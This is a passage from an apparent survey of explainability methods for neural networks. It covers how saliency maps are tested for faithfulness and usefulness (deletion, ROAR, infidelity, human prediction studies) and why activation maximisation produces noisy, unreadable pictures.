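Smoothing made the networks much less accurate, raising the error rate on ImageNette from 3.7% to 33.4%. Faithfulness held up better in a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far accuracy falls. Gradient maps of the smoothed networks scored slightly higher than those of ordinary networks on all three datasets, while integrated gradients got worse on Fashion MNIST (from 0.32 to 0.28) and better on the other two. These scores compare each map with the network it came from. They don't help someone who has to explain a model already in use, because the method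 replaces that model with a less accurate one.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. When they saw the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. The study did not test whether the students could use the maps to predict what the networks would do.

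## How can anyone test whether a map is right or useful?

A planted clue gives researchers a correct answer to compare a map with, but models in ordinary use, such as a hospital's classifier or a lender's scoring model, have no planted clues. For these models, researchers can remove the pixels or words that a map highlights and measure how the output changes, which is meant to test whether the map is faithful. They can also give the map to people and test whether it helps them with a task, such as predicting the model's next answer.

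### Deleting what the map highlights

The deletion test works like this for one image:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their importance scores.
2. Record the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patches, say the top 5%, with a filler such as black.
4. Record the confidence again, and repeat step 3 with the next patches until none are left.
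5. Average the recorded confidences, which gives the area under the deletion curve.

If the map is right about what mattered, the confidence falls early and the average is low. Suppose it starts at 0.9 and then falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with one map, and to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with another. The averages are 0.375 and 0.6, so the first map does better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good map gives a high average.

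A half-blackened photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may fall because evidence was removed or because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this unfamiliarity in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

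### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image and trained a network from scratch on the altered training images. They then measured its accuracy on the altered test images, with lower accuracy indicating a better method. They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks each time.

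They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

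On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, several popular methods did worse than random. Removing the pixels marked as important by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. An edge detector did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

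How negative scores are handled explains a little of this. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without averaging, made the methods slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so it presumably helped by moving pixels with large negative scores up from the bottom of the ranking.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods did find pixels that mattered.

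One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a network recognises horses by a photographer's tag, and a faithful map highlights the tag. A network retrained without the tags can learn to recognise the horses instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, other pixels may contain the same information, and they expect accuracy to fall sharply once all copies of that information are removed. This is a reasonable defence of good scores, but the map of the tag still scores poorly despite being faithful. ROAR measures how much the removed pixels help a network learn the label, which can differ from how much the original network relied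 on them.

### Why the shape of the hole matters

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that even a random choice of pixels can get an excellent ROAR score. They used CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and compared removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice used any information about the model. These are the retrained networks' accuracies:

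| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can use them to make up for scattered missing pixels. Removing a solid block, however, may remove a whole object, such as a bird. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the pixels removed by the other methods were more spread out. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the area they remove.

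Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by existing methods. Blurring a map uses neither the model nor the image, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, often by a small amount. The 2021 paper had already reported that smoothing one method's maps raised its score to Grad-CAM's level.

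Some of these improvements may be deserved. Blurring adds no information, but it could remove noise from a map, just as averaging several thermometer readings gives a better estimate than a single reading. The rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because they contained no information about the model.

The shape of a hole can also reveal the object that was removed. If a map picks out exactly the pixels of a heron, removing them leaves a heron-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. The map then scores poorly because it was precise. ROAD, a method by Rong and colleagues, addresses this by filling each hole with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. The result looks more natural, so researchers can test the original model without retraining it. However, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, point out that interpolation can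 also restore some of the evidence the test was meant to remove. Blurred maps also keep their advantage under ROAD. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Other measures keep the original model and compare its scores on altered inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out three of them. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicted, $\phi$ the list of importance scores, and $I$ a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, is

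$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^T I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $\phi^T I$ is the fall in the score that the importance scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

The remaining two measures, from DeYoung and colleagues, evaluate a rationale $R$, meaning a set of features that an explanation singles out, such as the two with the highest scores. If $x^R$ is the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with those features deleted, then

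$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good rationale should have low sufficiency, because it should support the prediction without the other features, and high comprehensiveness, because removing it should weaken the prediction.

These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model reads the review "superb, not boring" and returns these probabilities that it is positive:

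| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not boring | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.8 |
| not | 0.5 |
| not boring | 0.7 |
| superb, boring | 0.4 |

One explanation ranks "superb" as the most important word, and another ranks "not" highest. For "superb", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. For "not", they are 0.4 and 0.5. Lower sufficiency scores are better, which favours "superb", because that word can support the prediction alone. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, which favours "not", because deleting it does more damage.

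Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features in which each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. The full input scores 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An explanation that uses exactly these drops as its importance scores has an infidelity of zero if the tester only removes one feature at a time. But keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1, so it has the worst sufficiency of the three explanations.

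Those ideal importance scores are the ones occlusion computes. Occlusion will therefore always rank first on infidelity with single removals, so we can't use this metric to decide whether occlusion or Shapley values measure importance better.

### How reliable are the measures?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested the measures with statistics that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps of all 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and an edge detector.

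First they asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha expresses this as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. A method that wins on average may therefore lose on the particular image an auditor cares about.

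The filler and the order of removal also affected the results. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as filler, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. They also removed the least important pixels first, where the network's confidence should stay high for longer if the map is good. In that order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Edge detectors give low scores to areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, and painting over these areas removes little that the network needs. An edge detector can therefore do well on this test without using the model.

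Tomsett and colleagues also tried a measure that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting fall in the model's confidence. Its correlation with the usual deletion measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method, so the two probably measured different things. The researchers studied one small network and, because other models might give different results, present theirs as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable.

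A medical example from September 2026 shows how much the filler can matter. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three changed the pixel values. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch, so it needs no filler. The table gives average areas under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the seven explanation methods (lower is better):

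| How patches were removed | Random ranking | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

No method did much better than a random ranking with the black filler, which was far darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the model wherever it appeared. Attention masking separated the methods much more clearly.

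In Poolpol and colleagues' comparison, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the top two methods however patches were removed, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. These results support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and it is unclear whether the ranking would be the same for a better one.

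Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparing Grad-CAM with maps of the transformer's attention was unfair, because Grad-CAM produces a different map for each class while the attention maps are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, falling behind the 0.407 of a plain map of the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps therefore came from targeting the class being explained.

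Hsieh and colleagues found the same dependence on the filler in images, audio and recordings of brain activity. They tried zeros, interpolated values and values from an adversarial copy of the input, altered slightly to make the model fail. They checked each filler with random rankings, which should give the same result whichever end the tester starts from. The two results were generally closest with the adversarial filler.

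The method judged most faithful changed with the filler in all six kinds of data tested. For all five kinds of audio and brain data, a version of the gradient or SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, scored best with the adversarial filler. For three of the five, integrated gradients or gradient times input, which measure contribution, scored best with both other fillers. This is probably because a small adversarial change tests how sensitive the model is to a feature, while replacing the feature altogether tests how much it contributed.

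### Faithful for what purpose?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this plurality is to be expected. Nobody can check a claim until it is definite, and a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they are enough to support it. "Faithful" is not fully defined until someone specifies what the explanation is for, and the measures conflict because each completes the definition differently.

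When American lenders refuse credit, they must send a notice stating the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the baseline. The notice would list the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference between the two applicants' scores.

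The purpose of a refusal notice gives some guidance on which baseline to use. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it is meant to help the applicant qualify next time. Both are reasons to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One of the example methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

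The rules are less helpful when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments independently raise them by 3, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two problems would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

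Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking would assign no blame to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their framework gives an auditor a reason to reject some baselines, but a lender can still defend more than one list of reasons when the purposes of a notice conflict.

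The same ambiguity affects maps of images. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from "why dog?". Deletion and insertion address only the first kind of question because they follow the score of a single class. Erasing the whole dog would lower the husky score sharply without showing what separates a husky from a shih-tzu. For the second question, Elisha and colleagues remove the pixels that a map marks as distinguishing the two breeds and record the difference between the breeds' probabilities.

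### Do maps help people predict a model?

People can use a map only if they understand it, and removal tests don't measure understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a biased wolf-and-husky classifier before and after seeing explanations, and found that the explanations helped them notice the bias. But trust is an indirect sign of understanding. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether people could predict a classifier's answers.

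The study recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, and about 240 per task passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some people saw maps with the first five images, but nobody saw maps while making predictions, so a map couldn't give away the answer. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visual prominence, which didn't depend on the classifier.

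In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which untrained people find very hard. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the answers that people saw were wrong. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last of the three tests:

| Maps shown with the examples | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
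|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Visual prominence | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Maps clearly helped with the wolves and huskies, where Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map over the three tests together. With the leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a smaller but still significant improvement. No method helped significantly with the foxes. The prominence maps didn't help in any task, so the benefit came from what the other maps showed about the classifier.

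Colin and colleagues suggest that maps help when it is enough to know where the classifier is looking. A person can guess the rule if a map highlights the snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the ears' width or shape matters. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they had only three tasks, and the fox task differed from the others in other ways too. The classifier's mistakes on the foxes may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

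The study also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the two tasks where maps helped. This could mean that faithful maps are hard to read, or that deletion scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. Either way, a good deletion score can't replace testing a map on people.

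Highlighting the disease doesn't show that a medical map is right, since the map may fall on a lesion merely because the lesion stands out. In one malignant breast scan, every class-specific method that Poolpol and colleagues tried highlighted the lesion, even though the methods' overall deletion scores differed considerably. Poolpol and colleagues also cite a study by Wollek and colleagues in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, but their opinion doesn't show that the maps improve diagnoses.

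### Explanations that seem easy

People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted disease: a chart of each feature's overall importance to the model, a plot of how two features affected the prediction, a counterfactual (a change to the patient's data that would reverse the prediction) and a description of the whole model.

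For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other went beyond it. For the importance chart, a statement of the second kind was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. This was impossible to infer because the chart showed only how much these features mattered, not whether they raised or lowered the risk.

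On the first kind of statement, people were right 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. They rated the plot and the chart as easier to understand. On the second kind, they were right only 39% of the time with the counterfactual, and significantly less often with the other three. With the importance chart, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

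Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their evidence is suggestive but thin, because they tested only four kinds of explanation, and the importance chart and the plot were not significantly worse than the full model on the second kind of statement. There is clearer evidence that people inferred too much from all four kinds. The right answer was "impossible to infer" for four of the eight statements, but on average people chose it fewer than twice. The chart described a whole model, so people might make different mistakes with a map of a single image.

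Studies with people are still uncommon in machine learning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. In a spot check of 25 answers, the model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time.

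They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most often feature importance. Twenty-six said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

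## Why does plain activation maximisation give unreadable pictures?

Plain activation maximisation starts its search from random pixels, so there is no photograph to compare the result with, as there is for a feature-importance map. The only constraint is the range of the pixel values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran this search on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and got images full of noise and fine patterns that meant nothing to a person but strongly activated the network. Tuning the step size carefully did not help. If the search ran for long enough, some of what the unit detects usually appeared too, but the fine patterns dominated the picture. Several separate causes make these pictures hard to read, and some would remain even if the search worked perfectly.

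### Only the strength of the response counts

Suppose an image has three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a unit's response is

$$a(x) = 0.2\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_3$$

The strongest response is 0.21, at (1, 0, 1). The third pixel contributes only 0.01 of this, but it is as bright as the first, which contributes 0.2. A person looking at the picture would think the two pixels matter equally. Any positive weight, however small, pushes its pixel to the top of the range, and any negative weight pushes it to the bottom. In a colour image, the best picture for a linear unit would set every red, green and blue value to 0 or 1, so each pixel would have one of eight colours.

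The picture depends on the chosen limit as well as on the unit. If the limit were on the overall magnitude of the image, like the one Erhan and colleagues used, each pixel's distance from zero would be proportional to its weight, so the third pixel would be a twentieth as far from zero as the first.

Many small weights can also add more to the response than a few large ones, so a faint dependence on the background can contribute more than the object does. Twenty pixels with a weight of 0.2 add at most 4, while 10,000 pixels with a weight of 0.001 can add 10.

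In deep networks, the same objective rewards repetition. If a channel's response is averaged over all positions, an image full of ladybirds activates a ladybird channel more than an image with one. Zhu and Cangelosi's pictures for the class scores of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, often contain clusters of ladybirds or butterflies. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that newer methods still produce repetitive patterns on modern networks, along with features that have little to do with the unit. For example, a unit that detects part of an animal's face may be correlated with grass, because many animals in the training photographs stand on it. The objective doesn't exclude grass from the picture. If grass raises the response a little, showing it is faithful to the unit, but a viewer can't tell that the face matters more.

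### Strong responses far from any photograph

Training teaches a network to classify photographs, and leaves its response to other images largely unsettled. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two networks would classify with high confidence. One was LeNet, trained on MNIST digits, and the other was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm:

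1. Keep the best image found so far for each class.
2. Pick one of these images at random and change it slightly.
3. Run the changed image through the network.
4. If its confidence for any class beats that class's current best, put it in that place.
5. Repeat for thousands of generations.

In one version, the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns. The researchers hoped the second version would produce recognisable images, because people had previously used this kind of encoding to breed them.

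For digits, both versions produced images that looked nothing like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the static images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

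These searches maximised the softmax probability instead of the raw class score, so a confidence of 99.99% doesn't mean the class score was unusually high.

Many of the patterns contained a feature of the target class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many also repeated one element, and removing the extra copies by hand often slightly lowered the network's confidence.

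Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain activation maximisation gives unreadable pictures because a classifier only has to learn what separates the classes. If redness is enough to tell oranges from lemons, the image that scores highest as an orange is pure red, a colour no orange has. The set of possible images that a network assigns to a class can be far larger than the set of realistic ones, and the search can go anywhere in it.

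Showing the networks such images during training helped only partly. The researchers added the images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and ran the search again. For digits, the search still succeeded after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the new network had partly learned to recognise how the images were made. It assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator to the new class.

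Some of the patterns are specific to one network. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images made for one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%. A picture may therefore accurately show what one network responds to but show little of what networks generally learn from the same photographs.

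Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, also found responses beyond those to real images. They used a model that predicts how each part of the cortex responds to a video, and searched for a still image that would excite the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Maximising that region's response alone tended to excite many other regions, so they subtracted the average response of the rest of the cortex and added a mild penalty on the image.

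| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image had face-like features, but its predicted response was about four times that of the photograph. The comparison used only one photograph and one drawing, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap. Even with the subtraction, the pictures were not always specific to their targets. The picture for V3, an early visual area, excited the neighbouring area V4 more (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179).

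### Where the fine texture comes from

Much of the noise in these pictures consists of detail that alternates from one pixel to the next, known as high-frequency texture. Part of it comes from the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, illustrate the effect with a 16-by-16 image of ones and a 2-by-2 filter:

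$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a stride of 2, the filter covers each pixel exactly once. If the unit's response is the sum of all the outputs, the gradient at a pixel is simply the weight that landed on it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & \cdots \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 & \cdots \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & \cdots \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

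Each step of gradient ascent brightens three pixels in every block of four and darkens the fourth, so a grid of dots appears. With a stride of 1, all four weights would pass over every pixel away from the border. Each of those pixels would have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so they would brighten evenly.

The problem is more extreme in some networks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain 1-by-1 convolutions with a stride of 2. These pass a gradient back to only a quarter of their input positions.

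Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has a similar effect because it sends the whole gradient back to the position of that largest value. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of the gradient in ResNet50 was high-frequency and found a jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so training can't be the only cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over all the positions, reduced the high-frequency share.

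Texture remains a problem in recent work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation often produces texture when the unit is a learned direction meant to represent a concept such as "boat". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) calls convolutional blocks a major source of texture in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Olah and colleagues thought strides and pooling were an important part of the explanation, but did not think they fully understood it.

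The gradient is correct in these cases. In the example by Herdt and colleagues, darkening every fourth pixel does raise the response. The dots accurately reflect how the layer computes its output, but they don't show what objects the unit detects.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

An obvious remedy is to look for an image that both excites the unit and is probable as a photograph. Any penalty already does something like this. As Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the highest point of a probability density proportional to

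$$e^{\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)}$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ acts as a crude model of which images are probable. But even with a perfect model, the most probable image can be quite unlike the images that usually occur.

A biased coin illustrates why plain activation maximisation gives unreadable pictures. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Each sequence with about 600 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that nobody would ever see the all-heads sequence.

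The same thing happens with images. Suppose each value in a colour image 224 pixels wide and high is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. There are 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$, so it is highest when every value is zero, which is a blank image of length 0. But the square of each value averages 1, so the squared length of a sample averages 150,528 and its length is close to

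$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

Almost all samples have lengths between 385 and 391. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance that a sample is less than half the usual length is at most $e^{-9d/64}$, where $d$ is the number of values. Here that chance is less than one in $10^{9{,}000}$.

If we now add a linear unit, $a(x) = w^T x$, whose weight vector $w$ has length 10, the combined density is highest at $x = w$. This is an almost blank image with a faint pattern, and the unit's response to it is 100. Typical samples from the same density are $w$ plus Gaussian noise. Their length is still about 388, and the unit's response to them is also about 100, give or take 10. The most probable image shows the pattern without the noise, which helps someone who wants to know $w$, but it doesn't show what images that excite the unit usually look like.

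Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, but *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A sampler that steered towards images to which the model assigns high probability produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the settings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, the steered image was more probable than all the ordinary samples it was compared with.

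Blurring a photograph of a face always raised the probability the model assigned to it. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred photographs, this probability had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, as measured by its compressed file size. The blurring itself probably explains much of that correlation, since it both shrinks the file and raises the probability. A search that weighted probability heavily could therefore replace meaningless texture with a blur, rather than with a simple image that might be easy to understand, such as a cartoon.

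### One picture for several things

A unit may respond to several forms of the same thing. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet whose picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of the fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. Another unit responded to various kinds of ball.

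Other units respond to unrelated things. One in a later layer of GoogLeNet responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers often attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

A single picture misrepresents such a unit in different ways, depending on how the unit combines its evidence. Suppose $c(x)$ measures how cat-like an image is and $v(x)$ how car-like it is, and neither can exceed 10. If the response is the larger of $c$ and $0.9v$, the best picture shows a cat but no car, although cars can produce 90% of the maximum response. If the response is $c + v$, the best picture combines a cat with a car, and a viewer may wrongly think the unit needs both to respond.

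Choosing a different unit to visualise might help, but it isn't obvious which one. Olah and colleagues also made pictures of random mixtures of neurons, which often seemed meaningful, but less often than pictures of single neurons did.

### The search stops at a nearby peak

Gradient ascent changes the picture until any further small change would lower the response. In a deep network, many different pictures meet this condition, so different random starts can lead to different results.

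In the brain-response study, Bladon and Bent ran the search from five random starts for each of seven regions. All five pictures for the face area contained facial features, but in different arrangements, and the picture with the clearest face did not have the strongest response.

This evidence is limited because the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and the clearest face was a replacement they inserted into the set of five. They also recommend choosing pictures by inspection, but anyone who already knows that a region responds to faces will tend to choose the picture that looks most like a face. That picture then can't count as independent evidence of what the region does.

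Two of their other experiments show that the response only weakly distinguishes readable pictures from unreadable ones. When they allowed colour, the response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the image gained a layer of fine texture. In the other experiment, starting at low resolution and adding detail later, rather than starting at full resolution, raised the target's response from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average response of the other six regions. They think the low-resolution start lets the search form an overall shape before it can use texture to raise the response.

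Olah and colleagues also changed the search's route, by rescaling the steps so that fine detail developed more slowly. This can change which peak the search reaches, although it doesn't move the peaks.

### What better optimisation could fix

A perfect search would always find the image with the highest response, so the picture would no longer depend on the random start. It would also avoid texture that appears only because strides and pooling steer the search towards a poor local maximum. But where texture does raise the response, a better search would find more of it.

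The three-pixel example has only one peak, and its misleading brightness comes from seeking the strongest response within a fixed range, so better optimisation can't fix it. Better optimisation also can't make the most probable image typical, or make one picture represent a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers would have to look for something else, such as a varied sample of images that excite the unit, or choose a different unit.

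The network itself responds strongly to unnatural patterns, and whether these patterns belong in the picture depends on its purpose. Someone studying how an attacker could trigger a unit needs to see them, but they make it harder to see how the unit handles photographs. For that purpose, penalties and image priors (models of what natural images look like) can keep many of them out.

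## What do the methods for repairing the pictures do, and at what cost?

Every repair adds an assumption about pictures to the search. Mild repairs add little more than the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The strongest use a second network, trained on a vast collection of photographs, that can draw a convincing dog on its own. Stronger assumptions generally make a picture easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell which parts of it come from the network under study.

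### Penalties, blurring and jitter

The penalty on squared pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 is still common, usually together with a penalty on local variation. *SALVE* (2025) applies both to the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many directions, each meant to stand for one concept. The search maximises

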